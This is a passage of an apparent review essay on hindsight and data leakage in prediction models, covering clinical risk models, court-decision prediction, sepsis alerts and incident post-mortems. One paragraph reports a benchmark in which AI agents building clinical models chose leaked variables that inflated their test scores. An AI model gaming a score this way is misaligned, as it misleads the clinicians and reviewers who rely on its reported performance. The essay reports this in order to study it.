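A variable that is legitimate at one time of prediction can be leakage at another. Zhang, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *Systematic review of risk prediction models for catheter-associated urinary tract infection*, found many examples in a much narrower field than Ramadan and colleagues had searched. They reviewed 13 reports of models that predict which hospital patients will get an infection from a urinary catheter, and rated 12 at high risk of bias in their predictors. The most common problem was timing. Twelve reports described models for use when the patient was admitted or the catheter was inserted, and ten of those used values that nobody could know until later.

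The variable that most often caused the problem was the total number of days the patient had the catheter. Longer use gives bacteria more time to cause an infection, so this is a real risk factor, but nobody knows the total on the first day. The total can also be partly a result of the infection, because an infected patient may stay in hospital longer. In one study of stroke patients, those who became infected had their catheters for 21 days, compared with 7 days for the others.

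The most extreme case was a model for a neurological intensive care unit. In that model, a stay of more than 30 days multiplied the odds of infection by 272. The researchers had measured length of stay over the same period in which they looked for infections. Their training data also included only 17 infected patients, so the figure would be unreliable even without the timing problem. Small samples affected most of the reports. Zhang and colleagues attribute one model's nearly perfect score of 0.993 mainly to *overfitting*, in which a model fits chance patterns in its training data that won't recur in new patients. Leakage and overfitting both inflate scores, and reviewers can't tell from published papers how much each contributed.

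The one model that avoided the timing problem came from Taiwan and made a new prediction every day. On day five, it used the five days the patient had already had the catheter, which the staff would know. Its best version scored 0.758 in a test at another hospital. The only other model tested on separate groups of patients, from a teaching hospital in Seoul, scored 0.970, but it used the total length of stay, and its rules included urine culture results, which doctors use to diagnose the infection. Testing on new patients didn't expose this because their records contained the same late information. Someone comparing the two scores would probably choose the Seoul model. However, the gap doesn't measure leakage, because the Seoul researchers also compared infected patients with patients who had no catheters, which may have made the infected patients easier to identify.

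### Notes that record a decision to stop treatment

A note stored well before a patient dies may still have been written after the staff concluded that the patient was dying. *From Sentiment to Signal* (Martin-Loeches and Cai, 2026) discusses models that estimate a patient's risk from the tone of doctors' and nurses' notes. Near the end of life, these notes mention comfort care, limits on treatment, meetings with the family and bereavement support. A model that picks up on this wording will predict the death correctly, but the prediction is useless because it only repeats a conclusion that the staff have already reached and acted on.

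A timestamp can't show whether such a note is hindsight content, just as it can't for the antibiotics that reveal a suspected case of sepsis. The note comes too late to help decide whether to continue treatment, but a model could properly use it to estimate how many beds will be free tomorrow.

Martin-Loeches and Cai recommend checking that staff wrote every note before the time of prediction, and flagging language about decisions made after that time. They also recommend repeating the analysis without the last 24 and 48 hours of each stay, and reporting the results with and without those hours. A large drop in performance would suggest that the model depended on late notes, but it wouldn't prove that those notes contained leakage, because patients who die also tend to show their clearest warning signs in the last day or two. The cut is only useful as a test, since ward staff don't know when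 a patient's last 48 hours have begun.

Copying makes the dates even less reliable. In one cited hospital audit, 92.7% of trainee doctors' progress notes contained text copied from elsewhere, and 58% of the copied notes contained errors. A note stored today may describe the patient's condition yesterday. The model then gets old information labelled as new, which is the opposite of leakage, but the training record still misstates what the staff thought at the time.

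Martin-Loeches and Cai argue that leakage in this field comes mainly from language about decisions already taken, but they base this on how clinicians write and don't measure it. One result they cite suggests that the effect can be small. In a study of 27,477 intensive care patients, adding the average tone of the nursing notes to a standard severity score raised the AUROC only from 0.809 to 0.819, although the notes covered the whole admission. But average tone omits most of the notes' content, and a language model that reads the full text could learn much more from a sentence about comfort care.

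### Three tasks that researchers call prediction

Legal researchers have made the timing mistake so often that part of the problem is the vocabulary. Many papers say that they "predict" court decisions, but Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols (2022), in *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions*, divide the work into three tasks:

| Task | What the model reads | What it has to do |
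|---|---|---|
| Outcome identification | The full judgment | Find the verdict in the text |
| Outcome-based judgment categorisation | The judgment without the verdict | Infer the verdict from the rest |
| Outcome forecasting | Material from before the decision | Predict a verdict that doesn't exist yet |

Identifying the outcome stated in a judgment is useful as long as nobody mistakes it for forecasting. In *Automatically Identifying Eviction Cases and Outcomes Within Case Law of Dutch Courts*, Medvedeva, Dam and colleagues (2021) wanted to know how often Dutch courts evict tenants, without reading thousands of judgments by hand. A search for words such as "eviction" near the end of the text gave the right outcome for 86% of 912 judgments. It failed on sentences like "at this point, eviction is not necessary", which report the opposite result. A trained classifier reading the last 2,500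 characters got 92% right on a test set of 350. Since the task is to find the verdict in the text, including it in the input is not leakage.

Categorisation is easier to confuse with forecasting because researchers remove the verdict. They typically give the model the facts section of the judgment, which comes before the court's reasoning. But the court wrote that section after hearing both sides, and the waiter's case shows how much it can reveal. In an early study of the European Court of Human Rights, researchers also failed to remove some of the court's arguments that referred to the outcome, and later work had to correct this.

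Training on old cases and testing on recent ones keeps future cases out of the training data, but it doesn't remove hindsight from the text of the case the model is reading. Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications of the European Court of Human Rights*, apply this point to Masha Medvedeva's earlier work. That study tested its model on later years, but they still class it as categorisation because the text of each test case came from the finished judgment.

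### How few studies forecast

Medvedeva and Pauline McBride later surveyed 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions. Kapoor and colleagues report that only 12 of the papers, or 7%, actually predicted them. In her doctoral thesis, *Identification, Categorisation and Forecasting of Court Decisions* (2022), Medvedeva had already found that most available systems could not forecast future decisions, although their developers said they could.

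Kapoor and colleagues attribute the low count to the many papers that used judgment text containing the verdict. This explanation fits studies in which the model identified a verdict stated in the text, but it is too harsh on those that removed the verdict and kept the facts. The facts section of a judgment may reveal a lot or very little about the result, and the survey's count treats both cases alike. The count supports the claim that researchers rarely tested what they said they were testing, but it doesn't measure how badly any one model would do on a pending case.

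The shortage exists mainly because researchers can rarely get documents from before the decision, as with the tribunal claim forms. The European Court of Human Rights is an exception. When it takes an application forward, it often sends the government concerned a summary of the facts as the applicant describes them, and questions about the case. In a case against Hungary, for example, it asked whether "cramped prison conditions" had amounted to inhuman or degrading treatment. The court publishes these documents, called *communicated cases*, often years before it gives judgment.

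The European Court of Human Rights communicates only about 15–20% of applications to the government concerned and rejects most of the others without examining them in depth. When it communicates a case, it writes a summary and questions, and a lawyer with such a case can use a model trained on these documents. Someone still deciding whether to apply can't, because the court hasn't written the documents yet and the training data leave out most of the applications that fail.

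In 2021, Medvedeva and colleagues could name only four studies that forecast court judgments. The best known is *A general approach for predicting the behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz and colleagues, 2017), whose model correctly predicted 70.2% of the US Supreme Court's decisions from 1816 to 2015. Based on the paper's counts, always guessing that the court would leave the lower ruling in place would have been right about 60% of the time.

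Even this example is not entirely free of hindsight. The model used facts about each case that were in principle available beforehand, but legal experts entered them in a database after the case was over. Hindsight could hardly affect their record of which lower court a case came from, but it could more easily affect their decision about which legal issue the case raised. The whole database would fail the storage-time test, which seems too strict here, though the variables that required judgment would be worth checking.

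### What is left when the input is clean

Categorisation studies often report about 80% accuracy and forecasting studies about 70%. This difference does not isolate the effect of hindsight, because the studies cover different courts and periods, and some outcomes are easier to guess than others. To measure the effect, researchers have to use the same cases and change only the text. Medvedeva and colleagues did this with the communicated cases and found forecasting much harder than categorisation.

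The timing of the input also matters in a study of complaints against American lawyers, in which Karl Branting and colleagues tried to predict whether a bar association would investigate a complaint or close it. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Medvedeva and colleagues report that the text of the complaint alone gave a score of at most 0.52, and that adding background such as the lawyer's history raised it only to 0.55. The score reached 0.70 when the researchers added codes that intake staff had assigned after reading the complaint. The staff assigned these codes before the final decision, so a model used after intake could properly include them. But part of the improvement presumably came from the staff's judgment, and a model meant to replace the staff would not have their codes.

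*Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) reports forecasts of ordinary lawsuits in US state and federal courts. The model used only filings made before the outcome and was tested on later cases than those in its training data. It forecast settlements as well as wins and losses, whereas a collection of judgments would largely miss settlements. Its forecasts were right for about 60% of documents, compared with 45% for always predicting the most common result. Its most confident forecasts of a win or a loss were right 95–97% of the time but covered only about 5% of documents.

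Forecasting from clean inputs is still possible, and a model with a modest score isn't necessarily worse than one that scores 90%. But clean inputs don't guarantee good legal judgment. In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, the strongest predictor was how comparable earlier cases had ended, followed by the area of law and the types of parties. These are sensible things to use when estimating the odds, but a model could forecast quite well from them without working out whether a particular claimant has a good argument.

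## Experiments that remove or replace text written after the decision

An audit can show that a model received information it shouldn't have had, but not how much that information affected its score. To measure the effect, researchers have to delete the suspect material, or replace the whole document with an earlier one, and score the model again.

### Masking giveaway phrases in tribunal judgments

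Watson and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment of this kind on UK employment tribunals. They split 13,253 judgments into 33,158 separate claims, since one judgment often decides several, such as unfair dismissal and unpaid wages. The models had to predict whether each claim ended in a win, a loss or "other", such as an order for more evidence. For each claim, they received a description a few words long and a summary of the facts averaging about 80 words. Language models had written both from the judgment, with instructions designed to keep the outcome out of the summary.

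The instructions did not fully work. Two annotators with legal training read the 1,128 claims in the test set, and at least one of them marked the outcome as revealed in 289 (25.6%). This figure could be too high because it includes claims that only one annotator flagged. It could also be too low because the annotators were asked about outcomes that the text gave away, so they would have missed subtler hints, such as the waiter's missing log of hours.

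The researchers scored the models by *Macro-F1*, the simple average of the F1 scores for the three outcomes, on a scale from 0 to 100. A rare outcome therefore counts as much as a common one. The F1 score for losses, for example, combines the share of predicted losses that were correct with the share of actual losses that the model predicted. Because claimants lost about 49% of the claims, a model that always predicted a loss would be right about 49% of the time. But it would score 66 on losses and zero on the other two outcomes, for a Macro-F1 of 22.

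A simple classifier using three-word phrases scored 62.27, about as high as any model in the study. DeepSeek scored 47 without examples and 54 with five. The two annotators scored about 51 when predicting from the same short texts. Nearly all the trained classifiers did better on claims marked as revealing the outcome. This suggests that they used the revealing text, but those claims might also have been easier for other reasons.

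The researchers had DeepSeek check the classifier's 5,000 phrases for any that plausibly disclosed the result. It flagged 200, including "claimant failed to". They then ran three tests on the phrase classifier.

| Test | Phrases in training | Phrases in testing | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | All | All | 62.27 |
| Giveaways only | The flagged 200 | The flagged 200 | 56.07 |
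| Masked at test time | All | All but the 200 | 60.85 |
| Retrained | All but the 200 | All but the 200 | 61.62 |

The giveaways alone were enough to beat the human experts, but removing them lowered the original classifier's score by only 1.4 points, and retraining recovered about half of that loss. Watson and colleagues conclude that models use giveaways when they are available but still find useful signal without them. With 1,128 test claims, differences of around a point could easily be due to chance, so I would not rely much on the partial recovery.

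The comparison with people is also weaker than it looks, because the classifier was trained on 32,030 labelled claims, while the annotators had no labelled examples and spent about a minute and a half on each claim. A model can beat them just by learning how often each type of claim succeeds.

### What the surviving score is made of

In the invented set of 100 claims, removing the phrase "failed to prove" would have cut the score from 90% to 60%, because only the weak facts were left. In the real judgments, the classifier retrained on the remaining text scored only 0.65 points below the original. Masking cannot show whether that text contains evidence the claimant had before the hearing or hindsight that nobody put on the list.

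The list was rough. A law professor and a doctoral candidate each classified a sample of 30 phrases and agreed on 73% of them. DeepSeek's classification matched the candidate's on 67% and the professor's on 53%, which is little better than chance. One flagged phrase that pointed towards a win was "unauthorised deduction from", but "unauthorised deduction from wages" is an ordinary legal name for a claim about unpaid pay, and the waiter could have put it on his form. Watson and colleagues argue that the test needs broad coverage of strong cues more than it needs precision. That is fair if the aim is to show that a model uses giveaways. Showing that a model can do without them would require a nearly complete list, because when "claimant failed to" is removed, a classifier can still use a similar phrase that DeepSeek missed.

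Even removing every phrase that reveals the outcome would not change which facts the writer chose to include. In *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction*, Niklaus, Chalkidis and Stürmer (2021) collected 85,000 Swiss Federal Supreme Court cases and gave their models only the facts section, partly because it seemed less biased than the court's reasoning. They acknowledge in a footnote that the court drafts the two sections together and often words the facts to support the reasoning.

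A model can keep its score after one clue to the outcome is removed and still be relying on another. In *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained a model to tell from the facts section whether the court had found a violation. Its Macro-F1 score fell from 81.2 to 51.2 when they deleted the paragraph numbers from the test cases.

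Low paragraph numbers indicated a non-violation label because of how the court lays out its documents. About 2,600 of the 7,000 training cases were applications the court had declared inadmissible, which the dataset labelled as non-violations. In an ordinary judgment, a section on procedure comes before the facts. Inadmissible cases have no such section, so their facts begin at a lower paragraph number.

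Retraining without the numbers brought the score back to 82.7. This doesn't show that the numbers were harmless, because the models could have relied on another cue instead. The facts in inadmissible cases also open with a standard sentence that gives the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer. Santosh and colleagues found that inserting the word "represented" into a case with a violation flipped the models' prediction.

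They then trained the model to also ignore the country, the length of the text and a list of suspicious words. Its score barely changed, at 81.5. To see what it relied on, they compared the paragraphs that most influenced it with those a legal expert had marked as relevant. On the test cases, 34% matched, against 30% for the original model and 28% for paragraphs chosen at random. The expert marked only a few dozen cases, so these percentages are imprecise, but a model that predicts well for legal reasons ought to do much better than chance.

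A score that holds up after masking doesn't establish that Watson and colleagues' retrained classifier found real signal, though it may well have, since the type of claim alone helps predict whether it will succeed. They also masked text only for the phrase classifier. A modern language model can often predict a masked word from the rest of the sentence, and its pretraining data may have included the original judgment.

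### Replacing the judgment with an earlier document

Replacing the whole text avoids the need for a list of what to remove. For the same set of European Court of Human Rights cases, Medvedeva and colleagues gave their models either the facts section of the final judgment or the communicated case, which the court sends to the government before it rules. They trained the models on cases decided in earlier years and tested them on cases decided in the year shown.

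They compared a phrase-counting classifier with two versions of BERT, an early language model. Each cell in the table gives the Macro-F1 score (0 to 1) on the early document, then on the judgment.

| Year of ruling | Phrase classifier | Hierarchical BERT | LEGAL-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.64 / 0.75 | 0.66 / 0.82 | 0.58 / 0.82 |
| 2017 | 0.65 / 0.78 | 0.66 / 0.84 | 0.64 / 0.84 |
| 2018 | 0.66 / 0.78 | 0.67 / 0.83 | 0.64 / 0.86 |
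| 2019 | 0.65 / 0.79 | 0.64 / 0.92 | 0.60 / 0.90 |
| 2020 | 0.61 / 0.62 | 0.60 / 0.56 | 0.57 / 0.57 |

From 2016 to 2019, the phrase classifier scored 11 to 14 points higher with the judgment text than with the early documents, and the BERT models scored 16 to 30 points higher. On the early documents, the BERT models were no better than the phrase classifier. Their advantage appeared only on text written after the investigation, so someone comparing the models' scores on judgments would not have learned which was better at forecasting. The forecasts still had some value. In 2019, the phrase classifier classified 67% of early documents correctly, while always predicting a violation would have been correct 58% of the time.

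The gap is much larger than the one Watson and colleagues found, but it reflects missing information as well as hindsight. A communicated case contains only the applicant's side. By the time the court writes its judgment, the government has replied and the court has examined the evidence. A model given the early document therefore lacks both the slant of the finished text and much legitimate information, as Watson and colleagues also point out. On early documents, the models were worse at recognising cases without a violation, as one would expect if they had never seen the government's defence.

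Medvedeva and colleagues ruled out one simpler explanation, that judgments contain more text, by cutting the facts sections down to the length of the early documents. The phrase classifier scored about the same. They take this as a sign that the ruling affects how the court words the facts, but it could equally mean that the shortened text still contained the government's side.

Layout may account for part of the gap too. Medvedeva and colleagues also counted some inadmissible cases as non-violations, so their models could have picked up the same quirks that Santosh and colleagues found. This might help explain why the advantage of judgment text disappeared in 2020. Medvedeva and colleagues checked the length, vocabulary, countries and format of the 2020 cases and found no reason for the change. But on the 2020 judgments, the models still correctly classified at least 90% of the non-violations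 while missing more than half of the violations. That would happen if wording that used to mark inadmissible cases had started to appear in ordinary judgments. This is only a guess, and it conflicts with the finding that the format hadn't changed.

The difference between the two scores isn't a strict upper limit on hindsight either. The early documents include the court's questions to the government, which give clues to how the court sees the complaint. The researchers did not include those questions with the judgments. Without the questions, the early scores might have been lower and the difference larger.

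A fairer replacement would contain both sides' material but nothing written after the ruling. Elizabeth Tippett and colleagues did this in *Does lawyering matter?* (2022), predicting judicial decisions from the briefs that lawyers file. Lawyers slant their briefs too, but towards their own client and without knowing who will win. In *Legal fact prediction* (2025), Liu and colleagues start earlier, with the evidence the parties submit, and ask a model to predict which facts the court will accept. In the waiter's case, the model would predict from the bank payments and letters whether the tribunal would settle on 20 hours or 25. That is the hardest part of the case, and a model given "20 hours" as a fact doesn't have to do it.

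Text written after a decision is easiest to replace when an archive keeps old versions of the same record, as clinical trial registries do. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) uses these versions to test language models' forecasts of whether cancer trials will be completed. A trial's current entry gives the number of patients who actually enrolled, and a low number can reveal that the trial stopped early. The entry as first registered gives the planned number instead. Using the original entry therefore removes this hindsight while leaving most of the description unchanged.

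### Removing late variables from medical data

In tables of medical data, researchers can delete a suspect variable and retrain, whereas in text the same information may remain in another sentence. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) did this with ten types of model, all of which had an AUROC of about 0.89 with every variable included. Removing two variables that reflected a diagnosis already made lowered each model's AUROC by about 0.05, to between 0.8395 and 0.8440, so those variables mattered far more than the choice of model. Deleting prior stroke as well lowered AUROC by about another 0.008, but this smaller loss need not be leakage, because patients can report a stroke from years ago before they are screened.

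*A leakage-aware entropy screening protocol for structured biomarker panel evaluation* reports a much larger drop on a dataset on ovarian cancer risk. In a demonstration that deliberately kept every numerical variable, four of five classifiers reached an AUROC of at least 0.9999, which is not believable for a disease this varied. Under the audited protocol, AUROC was about 0.70. The audited models also used limited panels of biomarkers, so some of the drop may come from losing legitimate inputs. The cardiovascular comparison isolates leakage better because so little else changed.

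AI agents that build models make the same mistake as human developers. *LeakBench* (2026) gave agents clinical prediction tasks and checked the variables they chose. All eight agent configurations picked variables that would not be valid at the time of prediction. In one dataset, refitting the same pipeline without those variables lowered its area under the precision-recall curve from 0.28 to 0.14. This measure reflects the share of alarms that are correct across alarm thresholds, and it is more sensitive than AUROC to false alarms when the outcome is rare. An agent that searches for the highest test score is rewarded for choosing leaked variables unless its instructions or the scoring rule out information from after the time of prediction.

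### Masking discharge plans in hospital notes

Deciding which words to remove is also a problem with clinical notes. Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, studied 1,956 spine operations. The next day, 438 of the patients went home. The researchers trained a clinical version of BERT to predict these next-day discharges from notes dated before the patient left, then estimated how much each word contributed to the predictions. Words such as "discharge" and its abbreviation "dc" were among the most influential, because surgeons often write down their discharge plans on the day of the operation.

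In the training notes, the researchers masked the influential words that also appeared on a list of discharge terms, then retrained the model. For example, "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled" became "Likely home [MASK] if pain controlled". They left the test notes unmasked, so any change in the results came from what the model had learned. The retrained model made more cautious predictions and its probabilities were closer to the true rates, but it missed more of the patients who went home. Its AUROC did not consistently improve.

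Whether this is progress depends on what the model is for. A surgeon who writes "likely home tomorrow" is forecasting from information available that day, so the sentence is not strictly hindsight. Like the notes about comfort care, it is a proper input for a model that plans beds, but not for one that advises the surgeon who wrote it. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not separate invalid clues from legitimate planning.

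Masking words also leaves another possible leak, because the researchers excluded only notes from the day before discharge onwards for patients who stayed longer. The data could therefore include day-three notes for a patient who left on day six, unless another filter removed them. Those notes would show that the patient did not go home on day one. The sepsis dataset that Lasko and colleagues describe has the same fault, because its developers cut the two groups' records at different points.

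The same team's *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026) combines notes with other hospital data and appears to show a larger effect. Before words were masked based on their influence, the best model caught 82% of next-day discharges. Afterwards, three of the four models predicted no next-day discharges, even though their Brier scores improved from about 0.1 to between 0.02 and 0.03. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened, so lower is better.

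These figures don't describe comparable groups of patients. The precision and recall in the first table imply that about 23% of patients went home the next day, while those in the second imply about 4%. If only 4% go home, a model that gives every patient a 4% chance has a Brier score of 0.04 without using any information about individual patients. This difference could account for most of the apparent improvement, so the before-and-after comparison is weak evidence about the effect of masking.

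The notes may not have been necessary. In *Interpretability-Guided Auditing*, models that used only structured data, mainly the type of operation and patient demographics, reached an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.95. Staff know both on the day of surgery, but a developer would still have to check when the procedure codes reach the hospital's system.

### Sepsis alerts before treatment begins

Sepsis researchers have applied the same idea by discarding the late predictions of a model already in use. Epic, which supplies record systems to many American hospitals, sells a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Researchers usually test such models on the scores from before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis, but doctors may already have started treatment by then.

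In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues examined 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the sepsis criteria. The researchers took each patient's highest score before each of three cut-off times.

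| Scores included | AUROC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is slightly worse than random guessing. According to Becker's Hospital Review, Jenna Wiens, who led the research, suspects that some of the model's inputs reflect doctors' own suspicion of sepsis. The original model did use antibiotics as an input, and the blood culture cut-off alone lowered the AUROC to 0.53.

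But an earlier cut-off also removes legitimate data, and the scoring method probably made the result look worse. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within 5 hours of admission, whereas patients without sepsis typically stayed for 86 hours. A patient without sepsis who never had any of the four orders could be scored throughout the stay, and the highest of many scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few. This could explain why the model did worse than chance.

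Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022 that hospitals can train on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 before the sepsis criteria were met, and from 0.80 to 0.90 before the first sign that staff had recognised the illness. A model can therefore still score well with an earlier cut-off. However, the alerts were live, and the study counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert could have prompted the actions that later made it count as correct. The rate of sepsis stayed in line with past years after the hospitals switched the model on, which suggests that this effect was small.

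Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the complication by running the new version silently on 198,494 visits in Massachusetts. Under the same general definition of sepsis, the AUROC was 0.89, and it did not fall when they kept only predictions from before blood cultures or antibiotics. This is weak reassurance, because under that definition they already dated the onset of sepsis from the first culture or antibiotic. When they kept only predictions from before the lactate test, a more demanding cut-off, the AUROC fell to 0.75.

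Even that drop may not be due to leakage. The area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.24 to 0.38 at the same time, which suggests that the remaining group had a larger share of sepsis patients and fewer easy cases. About two thirds of all visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, most of whom are easy to tell from someone with sepsis. Among patients admitted through that department, the AUROC was also 0.75 without any treatment cut-off.

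How researchers combine a patient's scores can matter even more than when they stop counting them. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) found that the new version's AUROC was 0.86 when researchers used each patient's highest score before onset, but 0.62 when they judged every prediction separately. Only 4% of the individual positive predictions were correct. A nurse has to respond to an alert without knowing whether its score will be the patient's highest.

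## Post-mortems and the lessons AI agents write about their own runs

A *post-mortem*, the report that engineers or accident investigators write to explain a failure, usually exists only because something went wrong. Tribunals, by contrast, write judgments whether the claimant wins or loses, and hospitals keep charts on patients who recover. Masking phrases in post-mortems can't make up for the missing cases, because a model would need a record of the days when nothing failed.

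### What a post-mortem leaves out

*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of one AI agent system, draws on 22 post-mortems from April to June 2026. To be included, a failure had to reach the live system, escape the automated checks for a while, and end in a full post-mortem. For each one, the engineers had to trace the chain of causes from the first trigger to the symptom a user noticed, and explain why the failure happened then and not earlier. These requirements are sensible, but they all start from a known failure, so the collection would not include a similar chain of events that a safeguard stopped before it reached the live system. Similarly, Cook and Woods (1994) argued in *Operating at the Sharp End* that reviewers rarely call a person's action an error unless it ended badly or nearly did.

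Post-mortems also leave out warnings that no outage followed. Suppose a disk warning appeared on 9 of the 10 days in a year when a service went down, and on 90 of the 355 days when it stayed up. The post-mortems would mention the first 9 warnings, but nobody would write a report about the other 90. In a model's training data drawn from these reports, an outage would follow every warning, when the true rate is 9 in 99, or about 9%. The warning still deserves attention, since the risk on a day without one is only 1 in 266. But an engineer who shut the service down at every warning would do so unnecessarily 90 times a year.

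### The argument from safety science, and the reply

Safety researchers were criticising accident reports for hindsight long before anyone trained a language model on them. *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents* (Dekker, 2002) discusses the 1995 crash of an airliner from Miami into a mountainside near Cali, Colombia. The investigators concluded that the crew had been rushing, citing the captain's request to keep the speed up and the first officer's remark that they would "have to scramble to get down". Dekker objects that the investigators took these fragments from more than half an hour of flight, and that each had its own context. Rushing offers a simple link between a late departure and a crash, so an investigator who thinks of it will look for more evidence of it.

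The aircraft's manufacturer also listed the instruments that would have shown the crew they were turning off course. Dekker replies that this proves the information was available, but not that people busy with several other tasks would have noticed it. He gives just as little weight to investigators' finding a broken rule, because crews also depart from written procedures on flights that land safely, which is the same problem as with the 90 forgotten disk warnings.

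David Woods and Richard Cook argue in *Perspectives on Human Error* (1999) that reviewers oversimplify because they know which goal turned out to matter most. They describe a crash at Dryden, Ontario, where a captain tried to take off in freezing rain with ice on the wings. He seemed at first to have recklessly ignored an obvious danger, but the rules didn't allow de-icing with an engine running, and he couldn't stop the engines because neither the aircraft nor the airport had working equipment to restart them. Staying would have stranded a full plane and might have brought sanctions. The company had also overruled his earlier plan to leave some passengers behind and carry enough fuel to skip Dryden.

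The Dryden investigators reached these conclusions by reconstructing what the captain knew and wanted at the time. So people who know the outcome can still write a fair account of a decision, but this one took four volumes, and few companies would put that much work into investigating a website outage.

Cook argues in *How Complex Systems Fail* that serious accidents need several faults to coincide, so no single "root cause" exists. He adds that everything operators do is a gamble, including the actions that turn out well, although people mostly notice this after a failure. If he is right about root causes, the root-cause labels in many datasets for training models to diagnose failures are doubtful.

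However, people can often find a cause only in retrospect. Cook himself writes that complex systems always contain flaws and that it is "difficult before the fact" to see how they might contribute to an accident. A model that read only documents from before the failure might never learn which flaws are dangerous together. Dekker accepts that asking what would have prevented an accident can help people find countermeasures, and Woods and Cook say that organisations need evidence of incidents to improve.

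These positions are compatible because a post-mortem can be good evidence of how a failure happened but poor evidence of what the people involved should have noticed. A developer could reasonably use the Dryden findings to teach a model that freezing rain is especially dangerous at an airport without restart equipment. To grade the captain's decision, the developer would also need the reconstruction of his situation.

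### Models trained and tested on incident reports

Researchers have used incident reports with language models for several years, but they have not measured how much hindsight in the reports affects the models. *Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps for Cloud Incidents using Large Language Models* (2023) reports tests of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on more than 40,000 incidents at Microsoft, along with assessments of the results by the engineers responsible for live incidents. *OpsAgent* (2025) describes agents that learn from training on past incidents and from written reflections on them. Removing either one made the agents worse, so this material can be useful. Neither study separates the effect of useful facts about the system from the effect of hindsight.

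*CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) came closer to addressing the problem. The researchers collected 950 reports that Microsoft Azure, Google, GitHub and Atlassian had published after resolving incidents. The models were supposed to receive only what people knew when they first reported the incident, so two annotators deleted sentences that gave away the cause or the fix. The researchers then graded 375 root-cause answers from three models by hand and found 26.4% correct. Those models are now well behind the best, so the low score is weak evidence of what current models can do. Nobody ran the models with the deleted sentences left in, so we don't know how much those sentences would have changed the score.

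Some hindsight also remained after the deletions. One summary in the dataset describes a July 2022 fault in Google's support pages as lasting five and a half hours and affecting all users. Nobody could have known the duration when the fault began. Tran and colleagues acknowledge a different weakness in the labels, which contain only what the companies chose to disclose. Google attributed a delay in Gmail to a configuration change that "adversely affected how Gmail manages traffic". Engineers ended the delay by undoing the change, so the explanation is probably right, but a model can't learn much from it.

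Reports written soon after the event avoid some of this. In *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 12 past incidents involving Volvo's driverless mining trucks. They gave the agents the original fault ticket, the truck's recording and the software from just before the fix. Several agents analysed each incident separately, and only one of them saw the theory of the person who reported the fault. Hiding the theory had both benefits and drawbacks. In one case, the reporter misled a single agent that saw everything, but in another, only the agent with the reporter's theory found a fully correct explanation.

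The group of agents located the faulty file in 10 of the 12 cases, compared with 8 for the single agent. Two experts who knew the actual fix judged the group's top three explanations. One accepted an explanation in nine cases and the other in four. The study controls for hindsight but doesn't measure its effect, because it had no version of the test in which agents saw the later code and no experts who didn't know the fix.

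Research on aviation accidents mostly uses text that investigators wrote after reaching their conclusions. *Natural Language Processing of Aviation Occurrence Reports for Safety Management* (2023) describes a model that learned to write the "probable cause" section of US accident reports from the other sections. Those can include the investigators' analysis, so the model's input may already contain the reasoning behind the answer. Nanyonga, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2*, used the analysis sections of 300 reports to test whether small models could list the hazards, human factors and consequences they describe. Hindsight is harmless in that test because the models only have to find what the investigators wrote, but it would matter if someone used the resulting lists to train a model that warns pilots.

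Canale and Soulis (2026) come closest to a measurement in *ReplayRCA*. They recorded AI agents failing at simulated office jobs, such as working out refunds, and asked other models to rescue each run by changing one action. In one version, the model read the whole run and knew that it had failed. In the other, it watched the run step by step without knowing how it would end, and could intervene once, just before an irreversible action. The researchers then restored the simulation to the point where the model intervened and let the original agent continue from there five times. They subtracted the agent's success rate when it repeated its own action, so that the model got no credit for a lucky second try.

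GPT-6.1 Sol scored 14.5 points lower live than after the fact on the same runs, while three other models showed no significant gap. Sol's gap doesn't isolate the effect of knowing the outcome, because the later review also revealed everything the agent did afterwards and allowed a change at any step. The gap shows that a model good at explaining failures isn't necessarily good at preventing them, but it doesn't establish whether hindsight made Sol judge the agent's decisions unfairly.

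Older tests score a diagnosis by whether it names the same decisive step as an annotator. Canale and Soulis also cite a finding that always blaming the last step matches the annotator 67–96% of the time on those tests. A model trained on such labels could learn where annotators put the blame without learning what causes failures. In the replay test, forcing a strong model to intervene at the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points.

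### Bug reports that contain the fix

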